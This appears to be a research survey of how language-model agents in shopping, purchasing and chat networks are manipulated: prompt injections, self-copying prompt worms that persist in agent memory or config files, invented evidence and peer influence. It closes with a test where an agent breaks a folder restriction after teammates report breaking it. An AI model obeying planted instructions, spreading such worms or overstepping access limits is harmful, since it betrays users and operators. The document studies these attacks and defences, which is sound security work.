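Language-model agents that shop for people have to read sales talk, which is harder to check than a meter reading. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies these agents in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Each customer's assistant agent searches a list of businesses, writes to some of them, receives offers and pays for one. Another agent answers for each business. All the customers and businesses were fictional, and the businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in the other. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

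A customer wants certain items and amenities, such as outdoor seating. An order that provides all of them is worth twice the items' average price, and any other order is worth nothing. The customer's gain is that value minus the price paid. If the items cost $20 on average, a complete $18 order gains the customer $22, but an $18 order from a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer wanted loses $18.

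In the manipulation tests, a business added misleading text to its description. Three versions used familiar sales tricks: fake awards and certificates, invented reviews and customer numbers, and warnings about food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Two used prompt injection. The basic one instructed agents to choose the business, and the stronger one imitated an emergency alert and claimed the authorities had closed or were investigating the business's rivals. Bansal and colleagues compared the payments the business received in each case with those it received under an honest description.

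Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the five manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the stronger prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the manipulative business, and the two small models also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or invented popularity.

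The good results are limited evidence that agents can resist manipulation, because none of the five texts contained false claims about the menu, the prices or the amenities, the only things that counted towards the customer's gain. An agent could resist the fake awards just by following its instructions. A false claim about outdoor seating would have been a better test, because a careful agent would have had to take it into account.

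A business could also win without lying, by answering first. Assistants chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third, which gave fast responders a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In some tests, even Sonnet 4.5, the best at resisting manipulative text, took the first offer every time. This habit does no harm when the offers are equally good, but a seller of overpriced chairs could exploit it by responding quickly.

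### Strange arguments and small losses

Microsoft researchers followed this up with a simpler market and stranger attacks in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026). They paired one buyer with one seller. The seller had ten coffee beans and valued each at $4. The buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8, so any price between $4 and $8 benefited both. The agents had five turns to make offers, accept or walk away. The researchers counted a loss when an agent accepted a deal that was worse than walking away. For example, a seller took a loss if it sold all ten beans, worth $40 to it, for $30.

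They used a language model to turn 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about 30,000 bargaining strategies for the buyer. Many were absurd. One cited an invented treaty on coffee prices, and another claimed that the buyer's payment software was mathematically incapable of paying more. The buyer ran on GPT-5. With these strategies it inflicted a loss on Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% of interactions, on GPT-5 in 0.5% and on Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. (A note specifies that the GPT-5 version was GPT-5.1, and adds that forthcoming work found a similar pattern with GPT-5.4.)

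The effect on GPT-5 is small but probably real. When GPT-5 bargained with itself for 1,000 rounds without the strategies, neither side took a loss, whereas a 0.5% loss rate would have produced about five losses. The rate may also understate the danger, because it averages over all the strategies, and a real attacker would find the ones that work and reuse them. Huang and colleagues call the strategies reliable but don't report how often any single strategy succeeded on repeated attempts, so it is hard to tell how much an attacker would gain by reusing the best ones. They suspect that the strategies work because safety training covers tricks that fool people, and few people would fall for these, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

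Counting only losses leaves out milder manipulation. If a buyer uses an invented treaty to talk the seller down from $6 to $4.10, the manipulation isn't counted because the seller still makes a profit.

Most of these losses would be easy to prevent. Each seller knew that a bean was worth $4 to it, whatever the limit on the buyer's payment software, so an ordinary program that rejected any price below $4 would have blocked all of the sellers' losses. The purchasing network has no such simple check against a false report about a certificate, because the firm's own records may not contradict it. Huang and colleagues also mention a case closer to the false certificate report, in which Wall Street Journal journalists used fabricated official documents, among other tricks, to get free snacks from an AI system that ran a vending machine.

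### What makes a decision easy to manipulate

A rule with a sharp threshold lets a small lie have a large effect. Suppose the coordinating agent rejects any supplier that needs more than 30 days to deliver, and both chair suppliers need 28. If quote agent B reports 31 days for the cheaper one, the coordinating agent rejects it and the firm pays 6,000 euros more for its chairs. If the rule instead added 20 euros to the price of an order for each day of delivery, the same lie would add only 60 euros, and the cheaper supplier would still win. B would have to add more than 300 days to change the result, which someone would probably question. But the firm can't replace every threshold with a gradual penalty. A chair either has a valid fire certificate or it doesn't, so the firm needs better evidence for that input than for the others.

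Small false readings can also pass the checks by staying below the alarm threshold. In the two-meter example, adding 1 to one meter's reading moves the estimate to 10.5 and produces a residual of about 0.7, which is too low to trigger the alarm. Lowering the threshold would catch this false reading, but it would also produce more false alarms from ordinary meter errors.

An attacker benefits when the agent acts before a correction can arrive. The Associated Press quickly flagged its tweet as false, but prices had already fallen. The CFTC considered safeguards including trading pauses and checks on whether incoming data are reasonable. A pause is only useful if someone checks something during it, since the shopping assistants could have waited for a second offer and still taken the first.

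A decision is easier to manipulate when it depends on few independent inputs, as it did for the traders who relied on one tweet. Giving an agent more options does not ensure that it gathers more evidence. When Bansal and colleagues gave assistants 100 search results instead of three, most models still contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, and customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Inputs that start out independent can also lose that independence if the agents discuss them and give in to peer pressure.

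The damage also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Share prices recovered within minutes in 2013, but traders who had sold at the bottom did not automatically get their shares back. The CFTC's list of safeguards therefore includes policies for cancelling or adjusting trades. In the purchasing network, the firm can usually cancel an order more easily than it can recover a bank transfer, so the transfer is the natural place to require approval. If the firm pays only on delivery and can cancel until then, it has several weeks in which calling the certificate's issuer could still save it the 6,000 euros.

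## How a false message spreads from agent to agent

A false report about the cheaper supplier's certificate can start with quote agent A and reach all six agents in the purchasing network. It can spread as a *self-copying instruction*, which tells each agent that reads it to pass it on, or as a *believed claim*, which each agent repeats because it accepts the claim as true and the next agent needs the information.

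Suppose the overpriced supplier publishes a web page with a hidden instruction for agents to reject the cheaper chair and repeat the instruction in their next message. If A obeys, the instruction reaches the coordinating agent, and if that agent obeys too, it reaches all the other agents. A filter between the agents could catch the instruction because it has to include a request that never appears in a price report, though an attacker may still find a wording that gets past the filter.

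Now suppose the page only states that the cheaper supplier's certificate lapsed in March. Agent A reports this to the coordinating agent, which tells the compliance agent. A filter for commands lets both messages through because neither contains a command. Blocking every report of a lapsed certificate would stop the false claim, but the firm would also miss certificates that really have lapsed.

A false claim that agents believe is also harder to remove than a self-copying instruction. Deleting every copy of the instruction ends the spread, at least until an agent reads the page again. But even after every message about the certificate is deleted, a note by the coordinating agent that only one supplier qualifies might remain. A search for the false claim would miss that note because it doesn't mention the certificate.

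### Self-copying instructions in 2024

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a self-copying instruction called Morris II. It is named after a 1988 worm, a program that spread across the early internet by copying itself from one computer to the next. Morris II targeted email assistants that store incoming mail and retrieve related messages when they draft a reply. If an assistant retrieved an infected email, the instruction entered the model's context and could make the model copy it into the reply, which carried it to another person's assistant. The instruction could also make the model send spam or leak personal data. None of this required a user to click on anything.

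Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, used an image instead of text. Their agents chatted in random pairs, and in each round half of them asked questions and the other half answered. The asking agent picked an image from its album and sent it with the question, and the answering agent saved it. The attacker altered one image so that models tended to pick it and to give harmful replies when they saw it. The paper describes the spread with this equation:

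cₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)cₜ + βcₜ(1 − cₜ)/2

Here cₜ is the share of agents infected at the start of round t, β is the probability that an infected agent infects a healthy one by asking it a question, and γ is the probability that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The first term is the share of agents that were already infected and have not recovered. In the second term, cₜ(1 − cₜ) is the chance that a random pair has an infected agent asking and a healthy one answering. The product is divided by 2 because only half of the agents answer in each round.

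When very few agents are infected, 1 − cₜ is almost 1, so each round multiplies the infected share by about 1 − γ + β/2. The infection grows if this number exceeds 1, that is, if β is greater than 2γ. For example, if β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, the infected share grows by about 30% a round at first and levels off at 1 − 2γ/β, or 75% of agents. If γ rises to 0.5, the share shrinks by about 10% a round and the infection dies out. If agents recover fast enough, a network can therefore stop the spread without preventing every infection.

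The same reasoning applies to agents that don't chat in pairs. Suppose each infected agent contacts three others and infects each with probability 0.5. It infects 1.5 agents on average, and because this is more than 1, the infection tends to grow at first. Those 1.5 agents infect another 2.25 on average, and the fifth generation averages about 7.6. But the first agent has a one-in-eight chance of infecting nobody, and if all attempts are independent, the infection eventually dies out by chance about 24% of the time. In a small network, it also slows down quickly because many of the agents contacted are already infected.

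In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested a self-copying instruction inside a single application. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page containing the instruction, and the other agents refined its output in turn. In most tests, an attack counted as successful if the last agent gave the user harmful content, such as a malicious link, without revealing the instruction. The success rate was about 20% lower when each agent saw only part of the earlier messages than when every agent saw the whole history, because one agent failing to copy the instruction broke the chain. When agents saw only part of the history, an instruction that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent.

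These tests used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack succeeded more often against GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o was better at ignoring it. GPT-3.5 Turbo often garbled the instruction or failed to carry it out, whereas GPT-4o copied it accurately once it had obeyed.

In a second experiment, 10 to 50 agents talked in random pairs in a simulated town, with one agent infected at the start. The infection took 4.7 turns to reach every agent in a town of 10 and 6.3 turns in a town of 20, so doubling the population added less than two turns.

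The infection spread this well only because it also manipulated the agents' memory. Each agent could retrieve three memories at a time and chose them partly by an importance score from 1 to 10 that a language model assigned. GPT-4o gave the infectious text an average score of 1.94, and the infection died out after three turns. But the scoring model has to read a text to rate it, so the text can influence its own rating. When Lee and Tiwari added a line aimed at the scoring model, the score rose to 10 and the infection spread throughout the town.

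The proposed defence, *LLM Tagging*, puts the sender's name in front of each message so that the next agent can see that it came from another agent and not from the user. On its own, tagging reduced the attacks' success rate by only 5%. Marking, an older method that adds a special symbol to text from other agents, stopped every attack at first, but 76% of attempts succeeded after the attack was rewritten to get around it. Tagging and marking together stopped all the attacks. Tagging combined with an instruction never to change the user's request let 3% through.

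Those last two figures may be too optimistic, because Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones can get past defences of this kind. Tagging would not help against a false claim that an agent believes and passes on, because a tag, like a signature, only identifies the sender.

### Worms that live in stored files

An infection that exists only in a conversation may disappear when the conversation ends. But many agents now run for long periods and keep their tasks, standing instructions and memories in files, which the software repeatedly loads into the model's context. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, studied worms that use these files. They examined three open-source agent frameworks, whose names they withheld while the developers worked on fixes, and found a total of 31 files or similar stores that an agent could write to and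 that the software would later load into the model's context.

The worm starts with a message from an ordinary account in a shared channel, such as one on Slack. An agent saves some version of the text in a file that its software checks for tasks on a schedule. At the next check, the model treats the text as one of its own tasks and posts a message that infects another agent. Nobody has to do anything after the first message. The worm infected a chain of three agents within each framework and another three-agent chain that crossed from one framework to another.

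Both models that Zha and Wang tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied 100% of the time. They don't give the number of trials behind this rate, and neither model was among the strongest available in 2026. The experiment is good evidence that such a worm can cross between frameworks, but it doesn't show how often one would succeed against a stronger model.

Removing an agent's permission to send messages stopped it from infecting others, but it stayed infected. Removing its permission to write files stopped it from keeping the worm, but it still passed the worm on. Removing both permissions stopped the worm but also stopped the agent from doing its normal work.

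A file becomes dangerous when untrusted text gets into it and a model that can take risky actions later reads it. Zha and Wang therefore propose a defence that tracks which files untrusted text may have influenced and refuses to load them into such a model. It also blocks risky actions after a model has read something from outside. In the framework where they tested it, the defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated, and they report that ordinary work continued.

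That last result is surprising, because the paper's list of risky actions includes sending messages to other agents. Under a strict reading of the rule, quote agent A could not report a price it just found on a supplier's website until something other than the model had cleared the message. Whether the defence is practical for the purchasing network depends on how that clearance works, and the detailed policies are not yet public.

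Another worm from 2026, ClawWorm, targeted OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal agents. A message caused an agent to add text to its own configuration file, which OpenClaw loads at every start, and the agent then passed the text on to other agents. A trial counted as a success only if the text stayed in the file, the attacker's command ran after a restart, and the agent passed the text on. In the first published results, ClawWorm succeeded in 85% of 180 trials and spread up to five *hops* (transfers from one agent to another). In 2,250 later trials on five models, its success rate averaged 63%, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5.

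When OpenClaw's settings kept all of the attacker's commands from running, infected agents still passed the worm on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the block. An operator who looked only for damage would have missed the infection.

A worm that moves along a chain of agents must succeed at every hop. If each hop succeeds with probability 0.91, independently of the others, the worm completes five hops with probability 0.91⁵, or about 62%. But the hops may not be independent. If all the agents run on the same model, a text that fools the first will probably fool the second. In the extreme case, 91% of texts would work on every agent and 9% on none, so 91% of chains would complete all five hops. If each agent weakens the text by rewording it, later hops become less likely to succeed, and fewer than 62% of chains might complete all five.

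### False claims without an instruction

Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, tested whether a false claim could spread when the attacker had no control over any agent's prompt. Five agents discussed a fact for three rounds in a chatroom where each could read every message. The attacker had already altered one agent's model to give a false answer, for example that the baseball player Kenny Lofton plays football. That model had also been trained to support its answers with detailed evidence, real or invented.

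The table shows how easily a single agent accepts a false answer, measured before the chatroom was run. Each figure is the percentage of 1,000 questions on which the model repeated the false answer.

| Model | Nobody states the false answer | False answer alone | With evidence invented by the same model | With evidence invented by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 1.5 | 47.7 | 87.1 | 95.3 |
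| LLaMA 3 8B | 1.4 | 75.7 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.0 | 96.0 | 96.7 | 99.9 |

Invented evidence made Vicuna much more likely to accept a false answer but made almost no difference for Gemma, which accepted nearly every false answer even without it. On a second set of questions, LLaMA 3 accepted false answers slightly less often with invented evidence (85.9%) than without it (87.4%).

Even without a false claim in the prompt, these small models were often wrong. Vicuna answered about half of the questions correctly and Gemma about a third. An agent that can't say which sport Kenny Lofton played has some reason to believe another agent that appears to have the answer. The purchasing agents are in the same position, because a model can't learn from its training whether a particular chair's certificate is still valid.

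In the chatroom, the honest agents repeated the false answers more often as the discussion went on. Training the altered agent to offer evidence raised the false answers' success by 15% to 20% for Vicuna. It is unclear how much of this came from honest agents persuading each other, because every honest agent also heard from the altered agent in each round. Ju and colleagues also found that when honest agents stored the chat and later retrieved parts of it, the false claims still affected their answers.

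### When discussion corrects an error

The usual argument for letting agents discuss a question is that they will catch each other's mistakes. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with agents that were not trying to deceive. Three copies of the same model (Llama 3.3, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B) debated a question for up to five turns, after one, two or all three had read a passage that supported a wrong answer. The questions covered common sense, general knowledge and moral judgement.

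In the first tests, on one agent working alone, a false passage about the question reduced accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages usually reduced it by at most 6 points, so extra text alone did not explain the damage. The style of the false passage made little difference. Presenting the claims as rumours, propaganda, clickbait or in other styles changed the odds of an error by no more than about a third compared with a plain statement. A filter for sensational language would therefore miss many harmful passages.

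Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a simple majority vote to see what discussion added. The vote used three independent answers from the same model, with as many misinformed copies as in the debate. This comparison matters because two well-informed agents can outvote a misinformed one without any discussion.

When one of the three agents was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the simple vote. On moral questions it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 points when the debate ended in a vote. The misinformed agent had only one of the three votes in the simple vote, but in the debate it could also persuade the others.

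Debate was more useful when most of the agents were misinformed. With two or three misinformed agents, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B did better in debate than in the simple vote, by up to 24 points when the agents voted at the end and up to 29 when the last speaker's answer decided. Llama 3.3 improved on moral questions but not on common-sense ones, where it stayed 7 points below the simple vote. One possible reason for the gains is that agents don't always repeat a false passage they have read. In debates with one misinformed agent, that agent opened with the intended wrong answer only 30% to 64% of the time. So even when every agent has read the false passage, one may still give a correct answer that the others can adopt. However, when all three agents were misinformed, the debate's final answers were still 16 to 45 points less accurate than those of a single agent that had never seen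 the passage.

A misinformed agent had more influence than other agents because it disagreed with the group more often, although it was no more persuasive than any other agent that disagreed. In the first turn, it disagreed with 50% to 93% of its peers, while uninformed agents (those that had not read the passage) disagreed with each other in 7% to 39% of pairs. Agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first.

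A group can also reach the right decision without correcting the agent that was wrong. In debates among five agents on common-sense questions, only 10% to 36% of misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer had the right one by their last turn. The majority mostly won by outvoting them. That is enough if only the vote matters, but in the purchasing network, an outvoted agent might still record its false claim in the supplier file.

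Becker and colleagues added one sentence warning the agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points with voting, and it caused no significant loss when the passage was true. Adding a separate agent to list unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy, and in two cases lowered it by 7 or 8 points. Becker and colleagues suggest that the list came too late because the agents had already given their answers.

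The debates probably overstate the average harm from false text, because they used only passages that two judge models had confirmed were misleading. On the common-sense and moral questions, the unconfirmed passages did only a third to a seventh as much damage to a single agent. The debates may also make discussion look more useful than it would be in the purchasing network. The models could answer many of the test questions from their own knowledge, so an agent could contradict the false passage. If the coordinating agent, the compliance agent and quote agent A discuss a certificate that none of them has checked, they have only A's report to go on. Several rounds of discussion would probably make the error harder to correct, because the record would then show three agents in agreement. If the compliance agent calls the issuer first, the discussion might correct the error.

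### Does the spread die out on its own?

Agents rarely copy a message word for word, and newer models are better at refusing suspicious requests, so both kinds of spread might fade without any special defence.

Rewording weakens self-copying instructions. In the later ClawWorm tests, when each agent had to write out the worm's text itself, orders gradually turned into suggestions. Each hop succeeded 74% of the time, and the average chain lasted three hops. If hops were independent, about 22% of chains would complete five. But the attacker could avoid rewording by having agents pass on an installable software package, which stayed the same at every hop. Each hop then succeeded 96% of the time, which on the same assumption gives about 82% for five hops. Attackers can also prepare for rewording by using language models to search for text that keeps its effect after summarising and paraphrasing.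 Zha and Wang did this and report that the text survived better than ordinary attack text.

A false claim that agents believe has less content to lose when they summarize it. "The certificate lapsed in March" is short enough to survive almost any summary, and agents can pass it on without an instruction to copy it. A summary may also drop the claim's source, as A's note in the supplier file did, which makes the claim harder to doubt.

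Better models could stop an outbreak of self-copying instructions from growing if they reduced the attack's success rate far enough for the number of agents each infected agent contacts. An infected agent that contacts five others needs a success rate above 20% to infect more than one of them on average. In the ClawWorm tests, the attack succeeded 40% of the time even against Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model. Operators can also use hop limits to reduce the number of contacts, or quarantine to remove infections faster.

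It is less clear that better models resist claims that spread because agents believe them. Llama 3.3 was the oldest of the three models in the debate study, yet it lost the least accuracy in eight of nine comparisons. None of the three was among the strongest models of 2026, so the best ones may do better, especially on questions they can answer from their own knowledge. To check the claim about the chair's certificate, a stronger model would still have to ask someone who knows.

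An attacker may not need the message to spread far. A chain that succeeds 91% of the time at each hop will eventually end, but it lasts about ten hops on average, enough to cross a network of six agents. In the purchasing network, the false claim about the certificate only has to travel one hop, from quote agent A to the coordinating agent that chooses the supplier.

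## How one agent sways a group's decision

An agent that receives a false claim weighs it against its own opinion and what the other agents tell it. An agent's *influence* is the share of the group's final opinion that comes from that agent's starting opinion. Suppose the six purchasing agents each estimate the probability that the cheaper supplier's certificate has lapsed, discuss it, and end up at an average of 40%. If all six have equal influence, each starting estimate has a weight of one-sixth in that average. If quote agent B instead has an influence of 0.5, a starting estimate 10 points lower from B would have brought the final average down to 35%.

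Abedini and colleagues calculate this share with the *Friedkin-Johnsen model*, which two social scientists published in 1990 to describe how people revise their opinions in a discussion.

### The model, term by term

Each agent i has a starting opinion sᵢ, formed before it hears from anyone, and an opinion bᵢ(t) after round t of the discussion. An opinion here is a probability. In the next round it becomes

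bᵢ(t + 1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)

The first term pulls the agent back towards its starting opinion. The strength of that pull, γᵢ, is the agent's *stubbornness*, a number from 0 to 1. A developer can raise γᵢ by giving the agent strict standing instructions or by requiring it to consult a database.

The second term is the agent's current opinion, and αᵢ is its resistance to changing that opinion. The third term is what it hears from the others. The *trust weight* wᵢⱼ is how much agent j's opinion counts when agent i revises its own. Each agent's trust weights add up to 1.

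If γ is 1/3 and α is 1/2, the three terms have equal weight. An agent that started at 90%, is now at 75%, and has peers averaging 30% moves to 65%.

Stubbornness and resistance look alike over one round of discussion but differ over many. A resistant agent with no stubbornness changes its position slowly but eventually loses all attachment to its initial position, while a stubborn agent keeps some attachment however long the discussion lasts.

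### One agent that never moves

Suppose five honest agents start out certain that the certificate is valid, so they put the probability that it has lapsed at 0. The attacker puts it at 1 and never changes its answer. The honest agents are fully agreeable, meaning that γ is 0, and α is 1/2. In a complete network with equal trust weights of 0.2, each honest agent's opinion x becomes

0.5x + 0.5(0.2 + 0.8x) = 0.9x + 0.1

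The gap between the honest agents and the attacker therefore shrinks by a tenth each round. The honest agents have moved 10% of the way to the attacker's position after one round, 65% after ten and 90% after 22. They eventually agree completely with the attacker, because each compromise starts from the previous one.

The attacker doesn't need to be competent or especially trusted. Cutting its trust weight from 0.2 to 0.05 slows the takeover to 2.5% of the gap per round but doesn't change the final outcome. The delay could still help, since real discussions end after a limited number of rounds.

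If the honest agents keep some attachment to their own starting opinions, the takeover stops partway. With γ at 1/3 and α at 1/2, an agent settles where its opinion is half its own starting opinion and half the average of its peers. The peers' part of that mixture is the agent's *susceptibility*:

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − α + γα)

It is 0.5 in this example and 1 for a fully agreeable agent. At 0.5, the honest agents may never fully agree with each other either, because each keeps about half of its original difference from the rest.

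### The attacker's share in a network of six

With a susceptibility of 0.5 and trust weights of 0.2 each, the attacker's share depends on its position. The honest agents start at 0 and the attacker at 1, so the final average of all six opinions equals the attacker's share.

If the attacker is the hub of a star network, the other five agents hear only from the attacker. Each settles at 0.5, so the average across all six agents is (1 + 5 × 0.5)/6, or about 0.58.

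In a complete network, each honest agent hears the attacker and four honest peers. Its opinion settles at x = 1/6, the solution of x = 0.5(0.2 + 0.8x). The average opinion of all six agents, including the attacker, is then (1 + 5 × 1/6)/6, or about 0.31.

If the attacker is on a leaf of the star, only the hub receives its messages directly. The hub settles at 0.125 and the other four leaves at half that. The average across all six agents, including the attacker, is about 0.23.

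| Attacker's position | Attacker's share at ψ = 0.5 | Susceptibility above which the share exceeds half |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Complete network | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.23 | 0.87 |

Adding honest agents helps much less when the malicious agent is at the hub than when it is on a leaf or in a complete network. With twelve agents and equal weights, the share falls only to 0.54 at the hub, compared with 0.11 on a leaf and 0.16 in a complete network.

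In the purchasing network, quote agent B is a leaf, and the coordinating agent at the hub picks the supplier alone, so the coordinating agent's opinion matters more than the group's average. At a susceptibility of 0.5, B moves that opinion by only 12.5%. But 0.5 is probably too low for a question like the certificate, on which the coordinating agent has no information of its own. At 0.9, B would move its opinion by 51%.

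### What language models did

The model describes simple averaging, so it could easily have failed to describe language models, which argue in sentences. Abedini and colleagues tested it on six of them: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-235B and Ministral-3-14B. The agents answered 200 multiple-choice questions, 100 on common sense and 100 on which software tool suited a request. They first answered alone and then discussed each question for ten rounds, reporting a probability for every option each time. One agent had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer as its own opinion. The researchers fitted the equation to the reported opinions afterwards, and none of the agents saw it.

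The equation fit the opinions well, with an R² between 0.85 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. When the researchers fitted it to the opinions up to round 7 and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10, R² was between 0.77 and 0.97. Ministral, the smallest model, had the lowest scores. The forecasts are weaker evidence than they look, because opinions usually settled within ten rounds, and predicting that no opinions would change after round 7 might also have done well.

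The researchers also measured how often an honest agent switched from the right answer to a wrong one by round ten, on questions that every honest agent got right when there was no attacker. In networks of six, this attack success rate averaged 0.65 with the attacker at the hub, 0.24 with the attacker on a leaf, and 0.33 in a complete network.

These success rates are close to the shares of 0.58, 0.31 and 0.23 in the worked example, but that is a coincidence. A share is a weight in an average that includes the attacker's own opinion, while the success rate measures how many honest agents switched. The susceptibility of 0.5 was also only an example value. The evidence for the model is that the rates and the shares fall in the same order.

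Abedini and colleagues conclude that star networks have a lower safety margin than complete ones. Their own success rates support this only if the attacker has more than about a 22% chance of controlling the hub. If it is equally likely to control any of the six agents, its average success rate in a star is (0.65 + 5 × 0.24)/6, or about 0.31, slightly below the 0.33 in a complete network. A chance above 22% may be realistic, since an attacker who can choose its target will choose the hub.

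### Is a more connected network more dangerous?

An earlier study, *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), concluded that more connected networks are more vulnerable. It made one of six agents an attacker and had the group judge whether 153 statements were true or false. All six ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed. The five honest agents were about 94% accurate at first in every topology. After ten rounds of discussion, their accuracy was 84% in a chain, 80% in a complete network, 78% in a ring, 75% in a tree and 67% in a star.

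The complete network has the most links, though, and it came second. The attacker's position seems to explain the results better. According to Yu and colleagues' centrality scores, the attacker was at the end of the chain, the root of the tree and the hub of the star. Their star was also unusual, because its scores match a hub whose five neighbours are joined in a ring as well. The attacker was therefore one of three neighbours for each honest agent in the star, compared with one of five in the complete network.

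The Friedkin-Johnsen model produces similar results. With equal trust weights and a susceptibility of 0.5, the attacker moves the honest agents by an average of 7% in the chain, 15% to 17% in the ring, tree and complete network, and 25% in this version of the star. The model correctly identifies the chain as the safest topology and the star as the most dangerous.

The tests gave less support to the model's assumption that the malicious agent never yields to its peers. In the chain, ring and star networks, that agent's accuracy rose by an average of 36 points in the second round and then settled around 50%, so its peers partly persuaded it to stop giving false answers. An attacker who controls an agent only through a prompt may not get one as stubborn as the calculation assumes.

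The type of question mattered too. Average accuracy fell by 18% on the factual statements but only 3% on multi-step maths problems, perhaps because an agent can redo a calculation for itself. A claim about a certificate is more like the factual statements than the maths problems.

Later work doesn't support a fixed ranking of topologies either. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) measured how often agents carried out harmful tasks. Of the three topologies, a mesh (a complete network) had the lowest rate on one set of tasks, and a star had the lowest on another. A chain, the safest topology in NetSafe, had a rate of 42.5% on a set of coding tasks. *Topology Matters* (2025) cites work suggesting that hierarchical teams can be more resilient than flat ones, as the model predicts when the attacker is near the bottom.

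### Lowering the attacker's trust weight

Some defences discard the most extreme opinions before averaging, and others detect suspicious agents and cut them off. Abedini and colleagues adjust how much each agent's opinion counts. A central owner tests the agents on questions with known answers, converts their scores into trust weights, and attaches a weight to every message. The receiving agents are instructed to add up the trust behind each answer and follow the high-trust consensus.

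The researchers tried two ways of setting the trust weights. In the *warm-up* version, the agents first answer ten test questions, and each agent's weight is the square of its accuracy. An agent that gets eight out of ten right has a weight of 0.64 from then on. In the *random-update* version, every agent starts with a weight of 0.5, and the owner adjusts the weights after a random 20% of the real questions.

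The table gives attack success rates for the five models tested, averaged over topologies. In the last two columns, the attacker knows when the warm-up takes place and answers honestly until it ends.

| Model | No defence | Warm-up | Random updates | Honest during warm-up: warm-up only | Honest during warm-up: warm-up and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
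| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The warm-up worked well for every model against an attacker that always lies. Random updates helped four of the five models, but with MiniMax the attacker's success rate rose.

When the attacker behaved well during the warm-up, the frozen trust weights were much worse than no defence. Adding random updates undid most of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no trust weights. Abedini and colleagues point out that a real attacker would probably not know when the warm-up was happening.

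The 0.95 rate for GPT-OSS-120B suggests that the agents did not weigh the answers as instructed. Since it is an average over three topologies, the rate in the complete network must have been at least about 0.85. In that network, an honest agent receives answers from one attacker, whose trust weight is at most 1, and four honest peers, whose combined weight is greater if they got more than half of the warm-up questions right. The agents apparently deferred to the most trusted speaker instead of adding up the weights, so it would be safer to have ordinary software count the votes.

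In the equation, trust weights offer no protection from a malicious hub. Each leaf receives messages only from the hub, so the hub has a weight of 1 whatever its reputation. The published results average over topologies and don't show whether the defence did better in practice.

The defence also needs someone in charge who can test the agents on questions with known answers. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from their original setting, an open network of self-interested agents with no central authority. The firm in the example owns its network and could test the agents with orders whose certificates it has already checked. But if quote agent B lies only about one supplier, it will pass every test that doesn't involve that supplier. The researchers mention this kind of selective attacker as a problem for future work. Abedini and colleagues' institute reports that the study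 appeared at an ICML workshop in July 2026.

### Arguments that backfire and examples that work

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, an agent that pushes for an action can only pull the others towards it. A test by the security company Check Point, published in October 2026, found a case in which pushing had the opposite effect. Laurmaa, who worked on the test as a research engineer at the company, describes it in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*.

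The test agent ran on an unnamed frontier model and belonged to a simulated finance team. It needed a file to finish a report, but its instructions forbade it to open the folder that held the file. The correct response was to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a board with updates from ten teammates, all scripted by the researchers. The researchers ran each condition hundreds of times and counted how often the agent opened the folder.

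The agent opened the restricted folder in 33% of runs without any persuasion. The rate fell to 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied and claimed that several of them had already read the file, to 9% with an argument about costs and benefits, and to 17% when a teammate that had helped the agent earlier asked for a favour in return. In reply to one teammate, the agent called the rule "categorical".

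The researchers then had teammates agree to obey the rule and later report that they had reconsidered and opened the file. These teammates gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to do the same. One such reversal raised the rate from 33% to 48%. In the main experiment, which had its own baseline, the rate was 44% with no reversals, 74% with four and 98% with eight.

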